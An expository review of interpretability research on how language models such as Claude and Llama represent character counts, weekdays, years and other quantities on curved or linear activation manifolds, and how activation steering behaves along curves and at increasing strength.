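The group used a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. They averaged each feature's value at each character count and found ten features whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each has a hump-shaped tuning curve. One responds at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. At most character counts, two or three of these features are active, and the humps are wider at higher counts, as they are for number cells in monkeys.

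Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar humps, so the pattern does not depend on one training run. However, some features split. Of three features that cover about 20 to 45 characters, one responds at all line widths, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

For a second description, the group averaged the activation vectors in the residual stream after an early layer at each count from 1 to 150. They then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form one continuous, twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. When the group rebuilt the vectors from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight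 kinks near each feature's direction.

The features and the curve therefore describe the same code. The count can be read from which features are active and how strongly, or from how far along the curve the vector lies. The curve makes the later computation much easier to follow, but the researchers needed the features to find it. They had first trained probes for a count along a single line, without knowing that Claude keeps the current count separate from the line width, and made little progress.

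### Why the path bends

A linear probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so it accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance. The model's representation of the count could still be curved, because a curve can rise steadily along one direction while it bends in others, and a probe that uses only the steady direction will not detect the bends.

One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the curve is resolution. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take only one, but it would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to survive noise. Normalisation makes this worse because it removes differences in length and leaves only differences in direction. Measured from the origin, even an infinitely long straight line spans at most 180 degrees, which leaves an average of at most 1.2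 degrees for each of the 149 steps between counts.

A winding path can do better with few dimensions. As a made-up example, take four dimensions and give the count $n$ the vector

$$u(n) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 5\theta,\ \sin 5\theta), \qquad \theta = 2.4^\circ \times n.$$

Every vector has length one. The first two entries trace a circle once every 150 characters, and the last two trace another circle five times as fast. Neighbouring counts are now nearly 9 degrees apart. Counts of 10 and 40 fall on the same point of the fast circle, which repeats every 30 characters, but they are well apart on the slow one. A straight line with the same spacing between counts would be more than 22 units long.

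The winding has a side effect. The cosine between the vectors for two counts $d$ apart is

$$\frac{\cos(2.4^\circ d) + \cos(12^\circ d)}{2},$$

which falls from 1 to about −0.1 at a distance of 15 and climbs back to 0.65 at 30. Claude's count vectors show fainter rebounds of this kind, which the group calls *ringing*. They show that ringing appears when one starts with vectors that resemble only their close neighbours and squeezes them into a few dimensions. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

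The curve also lets the model compare two counts. The model can rotate one count's curve until matching positions point the same way, so the dot product of the two positions peaks when the counts match. On a straight line, the product would keep growing with either count and have no peak at the match.

The probes give little support to the resolution argument. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. The group reports the same error for a set of 150 probes, one for each count, so a weighted sum seems to recover the count about as precisely as probes that can use the bends. The comparison argument is better supported, because the group found the parts of Claude that make the comparison.

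### From token lengths to a line break

The attention part of a layer consists of several *heads*, each of which scores the earlier tokens and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

Five heads in the first layer make a rough estimate of the character count. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One of them makes this switch after about four tokens. While it attends to the newline, it writes a vector for a short line, based on about four characters per token. After the switch, it writes a vector for a longer line, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

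Each of the five first-layer heads writes along an almost straight line. The heads switch at different distances from the newline, so the sum of their outputs changes direction as the line grows, which produces the curve. Heads in the second layer then sharpen the estimate. The first-layer heads account for 93 per cent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across both layers account for 97 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis because attention affected the count four times as much.

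Claude stores the width of each finished line on a similar curve, at the newline token that ends the line. A *boundary head* then compares the current count with that width. Like any attention head, it computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and scores each pair by their dot product. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the cosine reaches nearly 1, and the best match for each count is a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no such structure in a randomly chosen head from the same layer.

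A single circle is enough to show how this works. Let the count $n$ be the point at angle $\omega n$ and the width $w$ the point at angle $\omega w$. If the head rotates the count by a further $\omega\varepsilon$, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(w - n - \varepsilon)\big).$$

It peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. One rotation therefore serves for every line width.

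One boundary head is not enough, because its output may be about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Claude uses several, usually in groups of about three, each with a different $\varepsilon$. Their combined output traces a curve as the number of characters remaining changes, and two dimensions capture 92 per cent of the output's variance.

Near its final layers, the model uses almost perpendicular subspaces to represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word. Both curves are now only moderately bent, perhaps because they cover about 15 values instead of 150. The activation vector contains the sum of the two, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91. Some of its errors occur because Claude predicts the wrong next word.

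### Changing the count

To check that Claude uses the curve, the group deleted the count subspace at one early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise.

They also changed the count directly in the passage about aluminium. At the last word they replaced the activation vector $h$ with

$$h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_{42}$ is the average vector for the true count and $\mu_c$ the average for some other count $c$. They made a matching change at the word before, and repeated both in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to turn the newline prediction on or off. A similar swap in the two dimensions for characters remaining also worked. Each swap uses a different vector for each target count, so it moves the activation from one point on the curve to another. It does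 not push along one direction with increasing strength.

The group then tried to disrupt the counting heads by changing the text itself. Some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to source code. The group inserted "@@" into the passage without changing the length of the line. The heads then split their attention between it and the newline, and Claude no longer predicted a line break, to which it had originally given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a smaller effect. The pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to lower the probability of a line break more, which supports the account of how the heads count.

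### Similar curves in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the study on public models. It found hump-shaped features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, including one that peaks near 62 characters and one that peaks near 69. Automatic labels often did not identify these features as tracking position. The signal was much weaker in GPT-2 models, which predicted at most a fifth of the newlines correctly. The best linear probe for the count reached an $R^2$ of 0.36 in GPT-2, compared with 0.79 in Llama and 0.87 in Gemma.

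In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters. T-Tech notes that this is close to the test's line width of 150 characters. The single turn may therefore come from the range of counts in the analysis rather than a fixed period in the models. Repeating the analysis with other line widths would show which explanation is right.

The open models also let researchers test whether the helical shape itself matters. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its internal representation of the count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. The average error in its line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training the representation towards evenly spaced points on a straight line instead reduced the error to 8.4, so most of the benefit came from a clearer count and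 only a little from the helix.

Todd and colleagues then copied just the three helix coordinates from the improved model into the original one, and the error fell only to 12.9. Llama relies on these dimensions, since deleting them had raised the error sharply, but most of the improved model's advantage must lie elsewhere in the activation vector.

The same method of comparison also appears in tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded at different distances from the end. In text with repeated strings of equal length, the heads' queries for the current position and their keys for the target length lay on matching curves, much as in Claude. The heads' output also signalled an approaching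 end in tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

### What the value of one feature means

If a feature peaks at 50 characters and has half its maximum value at 42 and 58, a half-strength activation could mean either count. Brain cells with bell-shaped response curves have the same ambiguity. A neighbouring feature that peaks at 60 resolves it, because that feature is more active at 58 than at 42.

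The feature is strongly active when the count is near 50 and weakly active when the count is some distance above or below 50. A weak value therefore doesn't show which side of 50 the count is on, but this ambiguity does not make the feature a range code. Someone who sampled texts at each activation strength could easily mistake it for one, because the weak examples would come from two separate stretches of the line and the strong examples from the stretch between them.

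Olah's composition-as-addition property appears to hold for character counts. The group could subtract one count's average vector and add another's, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged, and Claude behaved as if only the count had changed. The property concerns different features present together, and a line has only one count at a time, so it is not violated by the fact that adding the vectors for 20 and 30 does not give the vector for 50.

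Intensity as scaling can also hold. All points on an ideal helix are equally far from its axis, so no two lie on the same ray from a centre on that axis. Distance from the centre can therefore represent a separate quantity, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as Claude's confidence in the count. The centre need not be the zero vector, because the definition in Anthropic's 2024 update allows a constant shift.

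None of these studies reports scaling the count vector to see whether the count stays the same, and the result may depend on which component reads the vector. A linear probe would give a different count, because doubling the vector's distance from the centre doubles the probe's reading relative to the centre. For a boundary head, doubling the count's part of the query doubles its dot product with every width, so the best-matching width stays the same. But if all the lines in a document are equally wide, the higher score could draw more attention to the newline, and later layers might then respond as if the end of the line were closer. The count's representation could therefore meet Olah's condition even if some components that read it respond to a change in confidence as if it were a change in position.

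Unlike scaling the whole count vector, pushing a single feature changes the vector's direction. This happens, for example, if we start at a count of 42 on the four-dimensional path from earlier and add $\alpha$ times the vector for 50, treating that vector as the feature's direction.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Count with the closest direction | Length of the count vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 1.0 |
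| 1 | 46 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 48 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100.4 |

Steering with a feature moves the count towards the value at which that feature is most active, but no further. Extra strength only lengthens the vector, whereas it would keep raising the count if the model represented counts along a straight line. Normalisation then shrinks everything else in the lengthened vector, including information about the next word. No real line of text produces such a vector, because it requires a feature value far above the feature's peak in ordinary text.

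Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that feature activations in Llama 3.1 8B also form overlapping humps for other quantities. Some features for calendar years follow the decade and others follow the final digit. A final-digit feature peaks once every ten years, so its value is even more ambiguous. Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with one such feature moves the activation off the curve, and that this helps explain why single-feature steering often fails. Moving the character count from 42 to 60 along the curve would require raising the feature for 50, then lowering it as the feature for 60 rises.

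## Days of the week: steering along a circle and along a straight line

The days of the week are a simpler test of steering along a curve than the character count, because there are only seven and they lie roughly on a circle. In 2026, researchers compared steering around this circle with steering straight across it.

### What makes a feature irreducible

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so does any pair of one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore needed a test that separates a truly two-dimensional feature from two simpler ones. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent, so that

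$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

or never active together. A feature for location might split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. A feature with one direction per dog breed splits because a dog has only one breed. A feature that does not split in either way is *irreducible*.

Points around a circle are an example. However we rotate the axes, the two coordinates are dependent, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The points also don't fall into groups that each use only one coordinate.

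Real features meet these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measured two quantities. The first is the information that the two coordinates share, in bits, at the rotation that minimizes it. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature scores high on the first measure and low on the second. The days of the week in GPT-2 small scored 0.95 bits and 48 per cent, which makes them more irreducible than most of the candidates.

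Engels and colleagues drew the candidates from sparse autoencoders. Because these are penalised for active features, they tend to cover a plane with many similar directions, each for one part of it, rather than with two that would both be active for nearly every point. The researchers therefore grouped directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, the one for days ranked 9th for irreducibility, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th and the one for months 28th. In each, the points followed calendar order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

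Engels and colleagues say that these features are still linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They call the features nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. The circles are therefore evidence only against the claim that all features are one-dimensional, which Olah's definition does not require.

### Whether the models use the circles

To test whether models compute with these circles, the group used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have them without being able to do this arithmetic.

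In the two larger models, the group trained a linear probe to map the activation vector at the day's name to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to a different day and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle alone therefore carries nearly all the information about the starting day that later layers use.

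These results do not show that the models add days by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features that compute the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units, as suits decimal numbers, instead of every 12. *A Geometric Calculator*, from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, reports that a mechanism in layer 18 performs this addition for weekdays, months and plain sums. The two findings are compatible if the circle supplies the starting day or month and a general mechanism performs the addition.

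### One curve for activations and one for outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following such a curve steers a model better than following a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B similar questions about weekdays, months, letters and people's ages. They worked at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

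They reduced the activation vectors to the 64 dimensions with the most variance, then averaged the vectors of all prompts that had the same answer. They drew a smooth curve through these averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Each output became a list with one probability per day and one for all other tokens together. When Llama's answer is Monday, most of the remaining probability goes to Sunday and Tuesday, so the average outputs also form a loop. To measure the distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$, the group used the Hellinger distance,

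$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\rVert.$$

Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve closely, while straight-line distances between activation vectors matched them less well.

The group steered by moving the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve, which they call *manifold steering*, or in a straight line. At each step they measured the distance from the model's output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the output curve, as $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, and then summed the distances. A low total means that the outputs stayed close to those the model normally produces.

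| Task | Match with output distances: along the curve | Match with output distances: straight line | Total departure: along the curve | Total departure: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the group calls "teleportation". The weekday total of 0.93 suggests these jumps are abrupt. An even mixture of Monday and Friday is about 0.35 away from a confident answer of either, so the total allows fewer than three such outputs among the 50, and most of the straight path must give nearly normal answers.

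The comparison is not entirely fair. The group changed each prompt's activation vector only within the 64 dimensions on the curved path, but replaced the whole vector on the straight path, which removes other information about the prompt even at the two ends. Ordinary additive steering would keep that information. A straight path within the same 64 dimensions would show how much of the difference comes from the curve.

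### Why the straight path jumps

On a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre. January and July are opposite each other, as are April and October, so both pairs have the same midpoint, which cannot indicate any particular month.

No two of the seven days are exactly opposite on the circle, but Monday and Friday come close. They are three steps (154 degrees) apart through the weekend. The straight line between them passes 0.22 radii from the centre, on the weekend's side.

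| Share of the path covered | Distance from the centre | Day with the closest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Monday |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | Monday |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | Sunday |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | Sunday and Saturday equally |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | Saturday |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | Friday |
| 1 | 1.00 | Friday |

Most of the turn happens in the middle of the path, where the days also become hard to tell apart. Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday never appear. If the model scores each day by the dot product with that day's direction, Monday scores 1 at the start, but no day scores more than 0.20 at the midpoint. A token such as "The" with a constant score of 0.5 would score below Monday at the start and above every day at the midpoint.

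This is a likely explanation for a result that Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* demonstrates with Llama. Moving along the curve from Monday to Friday takes the output through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, while on the straight path some of the predicted tokens are not days. In the paper, the total probability of non-day tokens near the midpoint sometimes exceeded that of any single day, though the seven days combined may still have been more likely.

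A flat circle does not explain a direct jump from Monday to Friday, because it predicts that the output would briefly be a weekend day in between. But Llama's seven averages can differ in up to six dimensions. If each day also has its own component outside the plane of the circle, the midpoint contains half of Monday's component and half of Friday's, but none of Saturday's or Sunday's. The output would then tend to switch directly from Monday to Friday. The average of the seven-neuron patterns for 2 and 6 had the same problem, since it contained hardly any of the response to 4.

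Wurgaft and colleagues also showed this failure in a small video model, which they trained to predict the next frame of a scene in which a car tries to drive out of a valley. When they moved the model's internal state in a straight line between two positions, the frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. When they followed the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

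### Starting from the desired outputs

The group also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve between two answers, such as Thursday and Sunday, and searched for activation vectors that would make Llama produce those outputs. The search began on the straight line between the two averages and did not use the activation curve.

The path it found bent towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means a path lies exactly on the curve, this path scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The scores were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. The path needed for natural outputs is therefore close to the activation curve, though much less so for ages.

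This is good evidence that the shape matters for the output, but the group helped the search by limiting it to the 32 dimensions along which natural activations vary most. Layer 28 is also near the end of the network, where changing the activation vector affects the output fairly directly, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how earlier layers use the circle.

### The angle gives the day and the radius the strength

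Suppose we start at Monday on the ideal circle and add a growing multiple of the vector from Monday to Friday. The output changes from Monday to something else and then to Friday. This happens because moving in a straight line changes the angle of the resulting vector, which indicates the day, even though the pattern resembles a range code.

Testing whether magnitude changes meaning requires keeping the angle fixed and changing only the distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues did this in layer 5 of Mistral. They placed the activation at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model answered. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. If so, moving further out at Monday's angle strengthens Monday without changing the day, and Olah's condition that scaling changes only intensity can hold.

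The radius seems to reflect how strongly or confidently the model represents the day. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found a direction of "intensity" along which the circle widens, so that the shape resembles a cone. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) varied how certain the day was, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When the sentence favoured neither day, the activation in Llama 3.1 8B was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty. The activation stayed near the angle of one of the two days instead of moving to an angle between them.

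The straight path therefore fails partly because it passes through the region that represents "no particular day". As with the character count, increasing the steering strength does not help. Beyond Friday, the closest day is still Friday, and no multiple of this vector leads from Monday to Wednesday.

### Whether there is anything between the days

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the points between two days have meanings of their own, which would strengthen the case for following the curve. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation a little towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday.

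Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the researchers gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours, which indicates that Llama stores the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

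They also tested how later layers respond to movement around the ring. They changed the activation at the day's name in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. A small step along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. When they steered at layer 28 instead, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, the change was much smoother. The smooth transition from day to day may therefore come mostly from steering so close to the output.

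The group also looked for natural text that fills the gaps, using 32,799 web excerpts that end with the name of a day. The activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text moved all seven days together. After the group subtracted that shared shift, the points formed seven separate clusters.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days form seven "spokes", each with its own angle and a variable radius, rather than a continuous ring. There is strong evidence that the gaps between weekdays are empty, but the sensitivity measurements are harder to interpret because nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. When they averaged over all directions instead of moving along the ring, Llama was only 1.12 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves. They also point out that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend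 to quantities that vary continuously.

The circular arrangement is well established. A replication in Gemma 2 2B found the days in calendar order around a loop in both the activations and the output probabilities, though it did not test steering. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) compared several shapes for calendar dates in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A circle fitted best in all three models when the question was who did something first, but separate clusters fitted best when the question was about the season. A steering curve fitted on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

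### Years and other quantities along a line

Years do not repeat in a cycle as days of the week do, and researchers can often shift a model's representation of a year up or down along a fixed direction. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 models about properties such as people's birth years and the populations of towns. They recorded the activation vector at the end of the person's or place's name, about 30 per cent of the way through the network. They then used a form of linear regression to find a few directions that predicted the model's answer. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in birth years.

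They then added different amounts of a single direction and asked the question again. The table shows the model's answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. Strengths of −1 and 1 are the ends of the range that occurred in the training examples.

| Strength | Most predictive direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
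| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Stronger steering along the fifth direction never makes the birth year earlier. Along the most predictive direction, the years fall out of order at negative strengths, so the direction that best predicts an answer isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. Across 100 people not used in the regression, the rank correlation between steering strength and birth year averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfectly consistent order. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation but only 0.55 for longitude. Longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so steering along a straight line may work poorly for the same reason it does for days of the week.

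Values can follow a consistent order without lying on a straight line. Tiblias and colleagues found that a semicircle fitted twentieth-century years better than a line in at least one model. Suppose the years from 1900 to 2000 lie evenly along a semicircle, and we measure their positions along its diameter from −1 to 1. The year 1925 is at −0.71, 1950 at 0 and 1975 at 0.71. The years stay in order, but the first 25 cover less than half the distance of the next 25. Equal pushes along the diameter would therefore raise the year by unequal amounts and move the activation off the curve.

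*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that GPT-J combines both shapes in its representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, which lie almost on a straight line along the direction of greatest variation and also on circles that repeat every few units. The line is useful for comparing the numbers' sizes, and the circles are useful for properties such as the last digit.

The ages that Wurgaft and colleagues studied also form a simple sequence, but straight-line distances between them matched output distances poorly. The result may differ from the one for birth years because the two groups looked in different places. Heinzerling and Inui changed the activation at a person's name, well before the answer, while Wurgaft and colleagues worked just before the output, where the model has to distinguish each age from its neighbours. The models and prompts also differed, so we cannot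 determine the cause from this comparison.

Even where a line works, equal pushes along it don't have equal effects. For the German town of Zittau, the unedited model gave a population of 40,000. The smallest upward push raised this to 10 million, and stronger ones gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model tends to output numbers that are common in its training data. The directions also affected properties other than their targets. Pushing along a birth-year direction shifted the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which could be reasonable because people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, the directions affected unrelated properties almost as consistently as their target properties (0.53 against 0.65), which suggests that some of them represent "larger number" more than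 any particular quantity.

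## What happens as a steering vector is made stronger

Equal increases in steering strength often have very unequal effects on the output, as they did for the population of Zittau. Even a perfectly linear code would produce unequal effects, because a language model normalises its activation vectors and turns scores into probabilities. The unequal effects alone therefore don't show that the direction has a different meaning at each strength.

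### Equal steps in log-odds

The *odds* of an outcome with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the log-odds that a model expresses some concept are −4 without steering, and each unit of steering strength adds 1:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -4 + \alpha, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,4-\alpha}}.$$

| Strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
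| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve, a *sigmoid*. The first two units of $\alpha$ add 10 percentage points and the next two add 38, though every unit adds the same amount to the log-odds. Someone who looks only at the model's most probable answer would see no change until $\alpha = 4$, and then a sudden switch.

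Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities removes this curve, but other bends can remain if we add the vector in an earlier layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a model's predictions are log-linear only in its last layer.

### Saturation under normalisation

Take an activation vector $h$ of length 20 and a steering vector $v$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to it. After steering, the cosine between $h + \alpha v$ and $v$ is

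$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{400+\alpha^2}}.$$

| Strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with $v$ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Cosine with the original $h$ | 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Apart from constant factors, a later layer receives these cosines through RMSNorm. Raising the strength from 0 to 5 increases the cosine with $v$ by 0.24, while raising it from 20 to 100 adds only 0.27 and reduces the share of the original content from 0.71 to 0.20. Beyond a certain strength, steering therefore mostly erases the model's information about the text.

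Normalisation can make log-odds rise and then fall. Suppose the original content and $v$ favour the same token equally, so that its log-odds against some other token are the sum of the two cosines. The sum is 1 without steering, 1.21 at a strength of 5, 1.41 at 20 and 1.18 at 100. The peak comes at a lower strength if the original content favours the token more strongly than $v$ does. A score that rises and then falls relative to a fixed alternative is therefore a reliable sign of a range code, as proposed, only if the test corrects for normalisation or uses pushes weak enough to leave the rest of the normalised vector almost unchanged.

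### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what a difference-of-means vector should do at every strength. Their model is much simpler than a transformer. Each context has its own vector, a single matrix turns that vector into a score for every token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens that represent concepts, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group. They assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

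For each token $z$ they define $M(z)$ as its average log-probability after contexts with the target concept, minus the average after contexts without it. It follows from their definitions that steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

Their first theorem is that most tokens become more probable up to some steering strength and less probable beyond it. A token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average rises as steering shifts probability towards tokens with high $M$. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more probable. A made-up three-word vocabulary illustrates this for steering towards joy.

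| Strength $\alpha$ | "the" ($M=0$) | "happy" ($M=1$) | "ecstatic" ($M=2$) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a steering strength of about 2.25 and then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely, although the log-odds of "happy" against "the" rise by exactly 1 per unit of strength throughout. The combined probability of the joy words keeps rising. This is an example of the second theorem, that the total probability of the target concept rises along a sigmoid-like curve even though most of its tokens peak and then decline.

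By the third theorem, a weak push raises the loss on general prediction by approximately $\tfrac12 V\alpha^2$, where $V$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that the model would normally predict. Doubling a weak push therefore quadruples the increase. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so a push in either direction raises it. The formula is accurate only for weak pushes. In the example above, it gives a rise of 0.059 at $\alpha = 1$, but the actual rise is 0.088.

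This simple model has no normalisation, so a handful of tokens eventually end up with all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a different limit for a real transformer. As $\alpha$ grows, the output comes to depend only on the normalised steering vector, not the prompt. The loss then levels off because the output can't get any less related to the text.

They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. As predicted, the probabilities of most tracked tokens peaked and then fell as steering grew stronger. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at high strengths. Another language model judged whether sampled answers expressed the concept. The share of answers that did so usually followed a sigmoid, except where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

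At a strength of 200, steering towards medicine made words such as "cardiovascular" and "clinical" dominate, and steering towards joy did the same for "happiness" and "laughter". For these concepts, the direction kept its meaning far outside the range of ordinary text. Steering towards lying gave a less coherent mix of "truth", "thieves" and "spiritual". The theory correctly predicted which tokens would dominate only when the vector was added at the final layer, not at an intermediate layer, where most people steer. The general shapes it predicts therefore hold up better through the nonlinear layers in between than the details do.

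*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger emotion steering made Qwen2.5 models switch to Chinese, with words that matched the intended emotion. The limit at high strength may explain this. The prompt's language may have faded along with the rest of its content, so that the tokens the steering vector promotes most, some of them Chinese, took over. A switch of language partway along a direction also looks like a range code, but this explanation doesn't require one.

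### Adding steering to context

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* puts the straight line in log-odds to a more demanding test, by combining steering with examples in the prompt. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say certain statements, and measured the probability of the answer that fits a given persona, such as a narcissist. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers in character. Their formula, with $N$ for the number of examples, is

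$$\text{log-odds} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{r}.$$

The constant $b$ describes the model's initial tendency against the behavior, and $r$ is below 1 because each additional example has less effect. Steering contributes $a\alpha$ regardless of the prompt.

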